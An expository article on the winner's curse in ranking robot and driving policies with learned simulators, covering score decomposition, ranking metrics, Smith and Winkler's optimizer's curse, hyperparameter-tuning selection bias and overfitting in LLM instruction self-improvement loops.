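# The Winner's Curse When Robot and Driving Policies Are Ranked in a Learned Simulator

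## How a learned simulator scores policies, and why the top score is too high

In robotics and automated driving, a policy is a program that turns camera images and other inputs into actions for a robot or vehicle. Developers who train many versions of a policy can choose among them by running each one in a learned simulator, a model trained on recorded data to predict what the policy will observe after each action, and keeping the version with the highest score. The winner's curse is the tendency of that score to exceed what the winning policy achieves in the real world, because choosing the highest score favours versions that were lucky and versions that the simulator overrates. The term comes from auctions, where rival bidders estimate the worth of one object and the most optimistic bidder overpays. Here, a single evaluator estimates the merits of many different candidates.

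### From a starting image to a score

The candidates are often checkpoints, saved copies of one policy at successive points in its training. The last checkpoint is not reliably the best. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared checkpoints from epochs 46 and 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) on a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block. The earlier checkpoint did better than the final one by 10% on single attempts, and by 20% when one success in five attempts was enough. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) observe in *RACE* that a falling training loss, the error that training minimises, does not necessarily indicate which checkpoint will do best in use. The checkpoints therefore have to be compared in trials, which are slow on a real robot. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, cite the evaluation of OpenVLA, an open robot policy, which took 100 human hours for 2,500 attempts.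 At that pace, a hypothetical test of fifty checkpoints from one training run, with 100 attempts each, would take 200 human hours (own arithmetic).

A learned simulator, or world model, replaces the robot and its surroundings. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model by its function, which is to predict how the relevant parts of the world change when the robot acts. A policy need not predict anything, and a reward model assigns a value to an outcome without modelling what led to it.

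A rollout is one attempt at a task from a given starting scene. In the simulator, it begins with a real image, usually the first frame of a recorded episode, and an instruction such as "close the drawer". In the notation of Ma and colleagues, the policy π receives the observation oₜ, the robot's state sₜ where available and the instruction l, and returns an action aₜ = π(oₜ, sₜ, l). The simulator generates the next frames from this action and what has happened so far. These frames go back to the policy in place of camera images, so only the first frame is real. The loop repeats until the task ends or time runs out.

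Then a person, or a model that reads images and text, judges from the generated frames whether the rollout succeeded. The simulator score is the share of n rollouts judged successful. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, treat this share as a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random draws, because both the policy and the simulator can behave differently from the same starting image.

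Their system was later named WorldGym, and *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes in detail a run of it that covered 17 tasks with ten starting frames each. Each policy ran three times from every starting frame, for 40 frames each time, which makes 510 rollouts per policy. The judge was Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic that also reads images. It received frames 0, 20 and 40 of each rollout and gave three verdicts, and the most common verdict counted. On some tasks, a partial success received half credit. The experimenters also tested the judge on 48 real-robot episodes that people had already labelled, half of them successes. It agreed with the human labels on 42, and all six errors were failures that it marked as successes.

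*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) notes that driving developers have long tested policies in simulation before deploying them on the road. Learned simulators are now used in driving too. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) includes GAIA-3, a driving model, among those whose makers list policy evaluation as a use.

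### The four parts of a score

For candidate i in a set of K candidates, the simulator score splits into four parts:

sᵢ = tᵢ + b + dᵢ + eᵢ

Here tᵢ is the true success rate, the share of attempts at which the candidate would succeed in the real world under the stated conditions. The shared error b is the average error over the candidates and is the same for all of them. The policy-specific error dᵢ is the candidate's own error minus that average, so the dᵢ average zero. Running more rollouts does not reduce b or dᵢ. Rollout noise eᵢ is the chance difference between the observed score and its long-run value that comes from running only n rollouts. The split follows from these definitions, so assumptions are needed only for claims about how large the parts are and whether they depend on one another.

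Error that is the same for every policy does not change their ranking. Ariq and Ahmad (2026) prove this for learned simulators in general in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*. They show that the error in the gap between two policies equals the difference between the simulator's errors on each, so any error common to both cancels. A simulator that scores every policy 20 points too low still ranks them perfectly. Where real trials exist, developers can estimate this shared error, b. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on simulated tests of surgical robots, estimates it with the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success rates.

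Rollout noise gives a candidate's score over n independent rollouts a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), where p is its long-run score. Quadrupling n halves the standard deviation. If all fifty checkpoints of the invented sweep have a long-run score of 60% and get 100 rollouts each, the standard deviation is 4.9 percentage points, and about nine of the fifty will score 65% or more by luck alone (own arithmetic).

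Policy-specific error is harder to see and no number of rollouts removes it. Part of it comes from the simulator, which may generate a success where the robot would have failed; *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, notes that the policy then looks better than it is. In *DreamTrue* (2026) this happened mostly to weak policies. The experiment compared simulated with reference success rates in 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, and the baseline scores followed the line y = 0.919x + 0.087, with completions invented after failed grasps. By that line a policy that succeeds 10% of the time scores about 18%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time about 91%. (The reference here was a conventional physics simulator and not a real robot.)

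The judge can produce the same pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 passed six of 24 real failures, or 25%. If it passed the same share of every policy's failures, a policy with a true success rate of 20% would score 40%, and one with a true rate of 80% would score 85%. Twenty-four episodes are too few to estimate the judge's error rate precisely, but any judge that passes a fixed share of failures will raise the scores of weaker policies more, because they fail more often. These uniform errors do not reverse a ranking by themselves, but they shrink the gaps between policies, in this example from 60 points to 45, which makes it easier for irregular errors to reverse the order.

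### Why the winner's errors lean upwards

Suppose policy-specific error and rollout noise each average zero over the candidates and are unrelated to how good a candidate is. The winner's errors still tend to be positive, because candidates are ranked by scores that include these errors, and a positive error makes a candidate more likely to finish first. A very good checkpoint with unlucky rollouts can fall below a fairly good one whose behavior happens to suit the simulator.

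The highest score in a set is never lower than the score of the truly best candidate. If that candidate's errors average zero over many repetitions of the contest, and shared error is zero, then the highest score averages at least the best true success rate. No winner can have a true success rate above the best one, so the winning score is on average at least as high as the winner's true success rate, and strictly higher if errors sometimes change which candidate wins. Ariq and Ahmad add that a larger pool offers more opportunities to select an unusually positive error. The decision analysts Smith and Winkler quantified this effect of pool size in their 2006 work on the optimizer's curse.

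The condition about quality matters because if a simulator overrates weak policies in particular, the winner's policy-specific error may be below average, even though its rollout noise tends to raise its score.

When a developer runs the winner again on fresh rollouts, the second score is usually lower, because the luck in the first score is gone and the new luck averages zero. The policy-specific error stays the same, so rerunning the winner checks only for rollout noise.

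### Overstatement and selection regret

Two quantities measure the errors that can arise when selecting a policy by simulator score, and one can change without the other. Overstatement is the winner's simulator score minus its true success rate. Selection regret is the best candidate's true success rate minus the selected candidate's. The following example uses invented figures for three policies and assumes no shared error (own arithmetic). Each error column lists the policy-specific error first and the rollout noise second, in percentage points. The two cases differ only in that policies A and B swap their errors.

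| Policy | True success rate | Errors, case 1 | Score, case 1 | Errors, case 2 | Score, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | −2, +1 | 69% | +7, +5 | 82% |
| B | 60% | +7, +5 | 72% | −2, +1 | 59% |
| C | 50% | −5, −6 | 39% | −5, −6 | 39% |

In case 1, policy B wins with 72%. The overstatement is 12 points, and the selection regret is 10 points because A would have been the better choice. In case 2, policy A wins with 82%. The overstatement is again 12 points, but the regret is zero because A is the better policy. If both scores in case 1 also share an error of −15 points, B still wins, now with 57%. Its score is then 3 points too low, and the regret is still 10 points.

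A team that only wants to deploy the best of its checkpoints cares about regret. If it has promised a customer an 80% success rate, or must decide whether any checkpoint is fit for use, it also needs to know the overstatement. Without that, it would ship a policy in case 2 that fails three times in ten.

### Pearson, Spearman and MMRV

Developers usually defend a learned simulator by comparing its scores sᵢ with success rates rᵢ that they measured in real trials of the same policies. Pearson correlation is the commonest summary:

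r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

with s̄ and r̄ for the averages. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Any such line will do. Adding 20 points to every score leaves r as it was, so r carries no information about shared error. If the real trials recovered the true rates exactly, case 1 would have a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with the wrong winner, and case 2 one of 0.999 with a winner that scores 12 points too high.

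Spearman rank correlation looks at order alone. With gᵢ for the difference between a policy's rank in the simulator and its rank in reality, and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σgᵢ² / (K(K² − 1)).

Case 1 swaps the first two ranks, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. In case 2, ρ is 1. With three policies, ρ can take only four values, and in any small set a small change in the ranking can change ρ a lot. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark with four methods per task, pools its tasks for this reason.

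Li and colleagues found both measures wanting. Pearson correlation penalises a simulator that orders the policies correctly but not along a straight line, and it can swing widely when the policies perform almost alike. Spearman correlation counts a mix-up between two near-equals the same as one between a good policy and a poor one. Their alternative, the mean maximum rank violation or MMRV, weighs each mistake by what it costs in reality. For a pair of policies,

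V(i, j) = |rᵢ − rⱼ| if the simulator and reality disagree on whether i is worse than j, and 0 otherwise.

Each policy keeps its worst violation, and MMRV is the average of these:

MMRV = (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j).

MMRV ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In case 1, the simulator misorders only A and B, whose real rates differ by 0.10. A and B each have a violation of 0.10 and C has 0, so MMRV = 0.20/3 ≈ 0.067. In case 2, MMRV is 0.

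All three measures describe the whole ranking, but selection uses only the top entry. If the simulator in the invented sweep of fifty checkpoints swaps the best checkpoint with the second best, which is 10 points worse, and ranks the rest correctly, the selection regret is 10 points even though Spearman correlation is 0.9999 and MMRV is 0.004, both nearly perfect (own arithmetic). Published results show milder versions of this problem. Kim and colleagues compared ways of ranking twelve checkpoints per training run without any rollouts. On held-out demonstrations, two of these criteria tied on MMRV at 0.042, but their normalised regrets were 0.238 and 0.146, with wide, overlapping intervals.

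Ariq and Ahmad directly studied the effect of pool size on two simulated control tasks with 45 policies each. They measured ranking accuracy with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On a walking task, τ was 0.80, and normalised regret rose from 0.047 with 8 candidates to 0.083 with 32. On a running task, τ was 0.96, and regret was already tiny and fell further as the pool grew. The candidate pools overlapped heavily, so these results are evidence only about these two sets of policies.

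### Choosing a policy and training one

The policies discussed so far were finished before the simulator scored them, but developers also train policies inside learned simulators. *World-Gymnast* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning, or trial and error for reward, to improve a robot policy on generated rollouts. Such training can reward a policy for moving towards the simulator's errors, whereas a finished policy can only suit them by chance. *WoVR* (2026) describes how prediction errors build up over a rollout until the policy exploits them. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies and still be unsafe for optimising them.

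*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it scores one policy above another that performs better in reality. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, such as those that training searches through. A short list of finished candidates has fewer pairs to misrank, but the paper finds no general guarantee against reversals for finite sets either.

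Training a policy against a simulator can widen the gap between its simulated score and its actual performance, as a stress test by Ariq and Ahmad shows. They trained ten policies per task for 500 more steps against a frozen simulator. Average performance in the original environment fell on both tasks. The simulated scores also fell, but by less, so the extra training did not inflate them in general. However, one checkpoint on the running task dropped from 328.8 to 150.0 in the original environment while its simulated score rose from 371.6 to 372.9, so the simulator's overestimate grew from 43 to 223.

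## Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse: how the bias grows with candidates and noise

Decision analysts estimate the value of each of a client's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider an executive who is sceptical of a new analysis that looks fair, because she has followed such advice before and found the results somewhat disappointing. They conclude that her scepticism is justified, since even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest one will on average be worth less than its estimate.

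Smith and Winkler define the "true value" of an option as what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. A $50,000 study only estimates this value, while the full calculation might cost millions. Similarly, a developer with a learned simulator can estimate a policy's true value from cheap simulated rollouts, while the full calculation would take thousands of real attempts.

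Smith and Winkler call the gap between the outcome and the estimate the postdecision surprise, a term they take from Harrison and March's 1984 article *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*. A negative surprise is a disappointment, and the expected disappointment equals the average overstatement. *The Optimizer's Curse* also cites an earlier work, K. C. Brown's 1974 note on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for capital investment projects.

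### The proof and its one assumption

The proof condenses the earlier comparison between the winner, w, and the truly best candidate, m, into one line. Whatever the errors turn out to be,

s_w − t_w ≥ s_w − t_m ≥ s_m − t_m.

The left inequality holds because m is truly the best, and the right one because w has the highest score. The error in m's score averages zero if the scores are unbiased, so the winner's overstatement averages zero or more. The proof does not require the errors to be normal, independent or equal in size. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post explaining the paper, adds that the average disappointment is zero only if the estimates are certain to pick the best option.

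*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, uses Jensen's inequality to derive the same result for two equally good treatments. Because the maximum is a convex function, the average of the higher estimate is at least as high as the higher of the two average estimates.

The proof requires unbiased estimates, meaning that for any set of true values, each estimate must equal its option's true value on average. Rollout noise meets this condition. Policy-specific error is fixed for a given checkpoint and simulator, so it averages to zero only across candidates or across the simulators a developer might have trained instead. The results below therefore describe the average over many sweeps, with policy-specific error treated as a random draw.

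### Three worthless options

In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces the three-option example for engineering students in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

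The bias scales with the size of the errors. If three equally good checkpoints had rollout noise of 4.9 points and no other error, the winning score would be 4.1 points too high on average (own arithmetic). In one case out of eight, however, all three estimates fall below the true value, and the chosen option turns out better than its estimate.

Because the options here are equally good, selection regret is zero even though the overstatement is at its largest. *The optimizer's curse*, a statistics blog post from July 2026 with the same title as the paper, makes this point about decision trees, in which the decision-maker picks the better of two options at each of many branches. Even if every pick is the best one given the available information, the estimated value of the whole tree will be too high. A similar bias arises if a robotics team picks the better-scoring of two policies for each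 of twenty tasks and then reports the average of the twenty winning scores. If the two policies are equally good at every task and the rollout noise is 4.9 points, each winning score is 2.8 points too high on average, and so is the average of all twenty (own arithmetic). Averaging over tasks reduces the scatter of the errors but does not reduce this bias.

### Options that differ, and the 2007 correction

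Equal options are in a sense the worst case, because even perfect estimates of them would not differ. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with errors of standard deviation one. The disappointment shrinks as the options move apart, but the figures in the 2006 paper show it shrinking much too fast. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the problem, and Smith and Winkler (2007) traced it to an error in their simulation in a correction to the paper. The table shows some of their figures.

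| Δ | Expected disappointment, 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The wrong column still circulates, for example in Ben-Haim's 2019 notes. If three checkpoints are truly 7.7 points apart and their scoring errors have a standard deviation of 7.7 points, the 2006 figure implies an overstatement of 1.7 points, while the corrected figure implies 4.2 (own arithmetic).

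Selection regret, by contrast, is zero when the options are equal. At Δ = 1, the wrong option has the highest estimate 27% of the time, and each such mistake loses one or two units, so the average regret is between 0.27 and 0.54 (own arithmetic). Regret falls back towards zero once the options are so far apart that mistakes become rare.

### The normal case

With more than a few candidates, describing the spread of the true success rates is easier than listing each one. Let t be the standard deviation of the true success rates across candidates, and e the standard deviation of the total error, which combines policy-specific error and rollout noise. Suppose the true success rates and total errors are normally distributed and independent, both of each other and across candidates, and that there is no shared error. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(t² + e²).

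Let k(K) be the mean of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's score lies on average

k(K) · √(t² + e²)

above the average candidate. Part of this lead is real and part is error. For normal variables, the expected error of a candidate, given its score, is a fixed fraction of that score's distance from the average. The fraction is the covariance of error and score divided by the variance of the score, which comes to e²/(t² + e²). Since the developer selects on scores alone, the same fraction applies to the winner. Hence

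expected overstatement = k(K) · e²/√(t² + e²)

expected true lead = k(K) · t²/√(t² + e²).

The truly best candidate leads the average by k(K) · t, so the expected selection regret is k(K) · t minus the winner's true lead.

When the errors are large compared with the true differences, overstatement is nearly k(K) · e, so halving the errors roughly halves it. When they are small, overstatement is nearly k(K) · e²/t, so halving the errors cuts it to about a quarter. Regret cannot exceed k(K) · t, its value when the simulator's scores are pure noise and the choice is effectively random. Overstatement has no upper limit in the model, although real scores stop at 100%.

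### How k(K) grows

The highest of K draws is below a value v only if all K of them are, which has probability Φ(v)ᴷ, where Φ(v) is the chance that a single draw is below v. Ben-Haim differentiates this to get the density of the maximum. With φ for the density of one standard normal draw, its mean is

k(K) = ∫ v · K · Φ(v)ᴷ⁻¹ · φ(v) dv.

Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* notes that k(K) has no exact formula for general K, so people use tables or compute the integral numerically. A University of Washington table gives k(K) to five decimals for K up to 39, but misprints the K = 3 value as 0.34628 instead of 0.84628. For larger sets, Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest of K draws as 4.498 for K = 50 and 5.015 for K = 100. By symmetry, this gap is twice k(K). For still larger K, *Accurate approximation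 of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives k(K) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴, which agrees with the last three rows below to within 0.01.

| K | k(K) | √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.26 |
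| 500 | 3.04 | 3.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The right-hand column gives a popular approximation, an upper bound that shows how slowly the maximum grows. Gwern calls it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples". It is more than twice the correct value at K = 2, 24% too high at K = 50 and still 15% too high at K = 1,000 (own arithmetic). SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* warns that a large-sample formula for the range is a poor approximation even for samples of several hundred.

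The first few candidates therefore add most of the bias. Going from two candidates to ten adds almost one standard deviation to the expected maximum, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds about three quarters of one. These values assume normally distributed errors. Heavy-tailed errors, which produce extreme values more often, make the maximum grow faster.

### The sweep of fifty checkpoints

Suppose the fifty checkpoints in the invented sweep have an average true success rate of 60%, with a standard deviation of t = 5 points. The simulator has no shared error, and its policy-specific error has a standard deviation of 6 points. Each checkpoint gets 100 rollouts, so the rollout noise has a standard deviation of 4.9 points. All figures for this sweep, here and below, were calculated for this reference.

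The variances add, so e² = 36 + 24 = 60 and e is 7.7 points. The scores have a standard deviation of √(25 + 60) = 9.2 points. With k(50) = 2.249, the winner's score is on average 80.7%, which is 20.7 points above the mean for all checkpoints. Its true success rate is on average only 66.1%, or 6.1 points above the mean.

The overstatement is 14.6 points. Policy-specific error contributes 8.8 points and rollout noise 5.9, in proportion to their variances (the parts are rounded separately). The truly best of the fifty policies has an average success rate of 71.2%, so the regret is 5.1 points. If the developer reruns the winner on 100 fresh rollouts, its score falls on average to 74.9%, which is still 8.8 points too high.

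| Sweep | Winner's score | Winner's true success rate | Overstatement | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 checkpoints, 100 rollouts each | 73.1% | 63.9% | 9.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 50 checkpoints, 100 rollouts each | 80.7% | 66.1% | 14.6 points | 5.1 points |
| 500 checkpoints, 100 rollouts each | 88.0% | 68.2% | 19.8 points | 6.9 points |
| 50 checkpoints, unlimited rollouts | 77.6% | 67.2% | 10.4 points | 4.0 points |

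A larger sweep finds better checkpoints, but it inflates the winner's score more than it improves the winner. Going from 50 to 500 checkpoints raises the winner's true success rate by 2.1 points and its score by 7.3. In each of the three sweeps with 100 rollouts, the winner's apparent lead over the average is 3.4 times its true lead, because that ratio is (t² + e²)/t² and does not depend on K. A developer whose current policy succeeds 60% of the time in extensive real trials would expect the winner of the 50-checkpoint sweep to improve on it by 20.7 points, but the actual improvement would be 6.1 points.

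Unlimited rollouts remove the 5.9 points of overstatement due to noise, but the contribution of policy-specific error rises from 8.8 to 10.4 points. This error has more influence on which checkpoint wins once noise no longer lets some win by luck. A perfect simulator with only 100 rollouts per checkpoint would have a lower overstatement, at 7.7 points, and a lower regret, at 3.2 points, than the existing simulator with unlimited rollouts. Once the noise is smaller than the policy-specific error, improving the simulator or the judge is therefore likely to help more than running the existing simulator for longer.

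These are averages. The winner's overstatement has a standard deviation of about 5 points across many such sweeps, so nearly every sweep would overstate its winner, by anywhere from a few points to 25.

The growth of regret with pool size is harder to confirm from experiments. In the model, regret is proportional to k(K), so it should increase by a factor of 1.45 between 8 and 32 candidates. In Ariq and Ahmad's experiments, it rose by a factor of about 1.8 on one task and fell on the other. The comparison is loose because their pools of policies overlapped and may not have been normally distributed.

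### Where the simple model gives way

The model assumes that the simulator's errors are unrelated to quality. A judge that passes a quarter of all failures, as in the earlier example, breaks this assumption. If all other errors in the sweep of fifty stay the same, the winner's true lead drops from 6.1 to 4.9 points and the regret rises from 5.1 to 6.3. The judge also raises the average score by 10 points, which counts as shared error. Excluding this shared error, the overstatement hardly changes, at 14.5 points. The developer therefore loses part of the benefit of the sweep, and comparing the winner's score with the average would not reveal the loss.

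Rollout noise also varies slightly between checkpoints. At a long-run score of 75%, about the winner's level, it is 4.3 points instead of 4.9, so the figures above slightly exaggerate its effect. The noise varies more if some checkpoints get fewer rollouts than others. With only 25 rollouts, it is 9.8 points, and the checkpoint is more likely to finish first by luck.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on Smith and Winkler's paper, illustrates the effect of unequal errors with boxes of coins. Nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. A tenth box is accurately labelled 50. In the commenter's draw, the nine unreliable labels ranged from 36 to 60. The box marked 60 holds 15 fewer coins than its label shows and five fewer than the tenth box. When errors are independent and equal in size,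 picking the highest score is still the best way to find the best candidate. *Valuing Winners* accordingly expects unadjusted estimates to do well at minimising regret, since they use all the data to choose an option. When errors are unequal, a developer may do better by passing over the highest score. Smith and Winkler's proposed adjustment, a form of Bayesian shrinkage, can then change the choice as well as the estimate.

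### Neighbouring checkpoints

So far, we have assumed that each checkpoint's true success rate and error are independent of the others'. This is unlikely to hold for checkpoints from one training run. Two checkpoints saved a few hundred training steps apart will behave almost alike, so a simulator that overestimates one's success rate will probably overestimate the other's.

Smith and Winkler expected correlated errors in business decisions too. For example, estimates for several ways of developing an oil field may all rest on the same guess about how much oil there is. In a small example that Ben-Haim also reproduces, two options are equally good, and each estimate is either too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chosen option's estimate is too high on average by half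 the fixed amount. If the errors are always the same, the chosen option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the average bias is zero. Correlation between the true values, however, increases the disappointment because similar options are harder to tell apart, according to a summary of *The Optimizer's Curse*.

If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part common to all the policies and an individual part. The common part does not affect which policy is chosen, so the standard deviation to use in the formulas is that of the individual parts, which is √(1 − ρ) times the original. For example, if a simulator's errors on unrelated policies had a standard deviation of 10 points, and its errors on checkpoints from one run had a correlation of 0.64, the policy-specific error within the run would be 6 points, as in the sweep. A developer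 who estimates the error from tests on varied policies may therefore overestimate it for a single run. However, the true success rates within a run are probably closer together too, which increases the overstatement of the chosen policy's success rate.

Using the same starting scenes for every checkpoint has a similar effect on rollout noise. If the scenes happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, so luck in the choice of scenes no longer helps one checkpoint beat another.

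Correlation between neighbouring checkpoints needs a different calculation, because early and late checkpoints may still differ a great deal. In an extreme case, the fifty checkpoints form ten groups of five, and those within a group have the same true success rate and policy-specific error, differing only in rollout noise. The overstatement is then about 14.2 points, almost as much as for fifty independent checkpoints and well above the 10.0 points that a sweep of ten would produce. Policy-specific error contributes 6.5 points instead of 8.8, because there are only ten different policies. Rollout noise contributes 7.6 instead of 5.9, because each group has five chances to get a lucky score. The winner's true lead falls to 4.5 points, because the sweep contains only ten distinct true success rates.

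Near-duplicate checkpoints add little to the search, but they give noise more chances to inflate the top score. The developer can reduce this effect by averaging the five scores in each group and choosing among the ten averages. Each average uses 500 rollouts. The overstatement drops from 14.2 to 7.7 points, and the winner's true lead rises slightly, from 4.5 to 4.7. In a real training run, the groups would not have sharp borders, and averaging over too many neighbours could hide a checkpoint that is better than those around it.

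The scores offer a rough check on how alike neighbouring checkpoints are. If two adjacent checkpoints had the same long-run score, rollout noise alone would give the difference between their observed scores a standard deviation of 6.9 points. If they differed as much as checkpoints in the independent sweep do, the standard deviation would be 13.0 points. A standard deviation close to 6.9 points along the whole run would suggest that neighbours are near-duplicates in the simulator. They could still perform differently on the real robot, because an opposite simulator error can cancel out a true difference.

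## Hyperparameter tuning: what happens when one test set is used to choose and to report

Choosing a checkpoint by its score is a special case of hyperparameter tuning, an older practice in machine learning. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns during training. Its hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses, such as the length of training, which is what choosing a checkpoint tunes, or the strength of the penalty on complicated models. To find good settings, developers train one model per setting, score each on a validation set of examples not used in training, and keep the best. Reporting the winner's accuracy without bias requires a third set of examples, the test set, which influenced neither the training nor the choice. When data are scarce, developers may be tempted to skip the test set and report the winner's validation score.

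### The original results, from 2006 and 2010

Two papers from the 2000s and early 2010s showed how much using the same test set to choose hyperparameters and report performance can distort results. The papers are dated, since they studied small classifiers (programs that sort examples into classes) on data sets of at most a few thousand examples, but later work builds on them.

*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) addresses gene-expression studies, which take thousands of measurements from a few patients. Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 artificial data sets, each with 20 samples from each of two classes and 6,000 features that carried no information about the class, so no classifier could do better than 50% error. They tuned each classifier by cross-validation, which splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests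 on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. Then they tested the classifier with the best setting on 20,000 new samples.

The winning setting's cross-validation error averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another, while the true error was 50% for both. On more than a fifth of the data sets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low. To explain this, Varma and Simon suppose that K settings have the same true error and that each estimate is equally likely to be above or below it. The lowest estimate is then too low with probability 1 − (1/2)ᴷ, which is 97% for five settings. The formula assumes the estimates are independent, but estimates from the same 40 samples tend to be too high or too low together, so the real probability is lower.

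Their remedy, nested cross-validation, treats tuning as part of training. An outer loop sets aside each of the 40 samples in turn. An inner loop tunes the classifier by cross-validation on the other 39, and the tuned classifier then predicts the class of the sample set aside. This removes the bias because no sample is used to tune the classifier that predicts its class. The result describes the whole procedure of tuning and training, and different rounds may choose different settings. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014) notes that the statistician Stone had already described the same procedure, and credits Varma and Simon with showing how large the bias is in practice.

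Nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2% on the pure-noise data, where the true error was 50.0%, and 35.3% on data with some real signal, where the true error was 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute both overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that cannot explain the overestimate on pure noise, where more data does not help. A more likely cause there is that setting one sample aside leaves 19 of its class and 20 of the other, which biases the classifier towards the wrong class.

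Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that tuning can lead to a worse choice of hyperparameters. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 samples and adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to lower the cross-validation error. That error kept falling, but the true error fell for 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because further tuning fitted the peculiarities of each data set.

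They also compared two versions of a classifier on 13 benchmark data sets. The simple version has one adjustable width for all input features, and the flexible version has a separate width for each. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with the right settings it can never be worse. After tuning, the flexible version had the better selection score on 11 data sets but the higher test error on ten. On the *heart* data set, the flexible version had a selection score of 37.0 and the simple version 42.6 (lower is better), yet their test errors were 22.8% and 16.7%, respectively.

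With 256 validation examples instead of 64, the chosen settings clustered more tightly around the best ones. Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as lack of bias. They also warn that reporting the score used for tuning can distort comparisons between methods, because it favours those that overfit the score most. Choosing among methods adds to the bias. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (2009) found a considerable optimistic bias in reporting only the best of 124 classifier variants. Nested cross-validation could in theory cover this choice as well, but according to the paper it would require an extreme amount of computation.

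### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

The current evidence comes from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, October 2026), a study of language models that improve their own instructions. Hu and Tang gave Qwen models a one-sentence instruction for a task. In each of 20 generations, the model was given the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four rewrites. The best rewrite replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stayed the same in every generation. Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on another 600 items held out from selection.

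The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses before the main runs and repeated each configuration eight times. The table shows the average results in percentage points. Inflation is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy, and the real gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction.

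| Task and model size | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion parameters | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

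The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the score on 16 items rose by 12.5 points over the run while real accuracy fell slightly. The larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but not clearly on the other tasks.

The inflation grew over the run. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten, after subtracting the starting instruction's own luck on those items. Most rewrites after the first generation were harmful, which makes the problem worse because a harmful rewrite can only win by luck. When a rewrite that is truly worse by one standard deviation of the noise wins, its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

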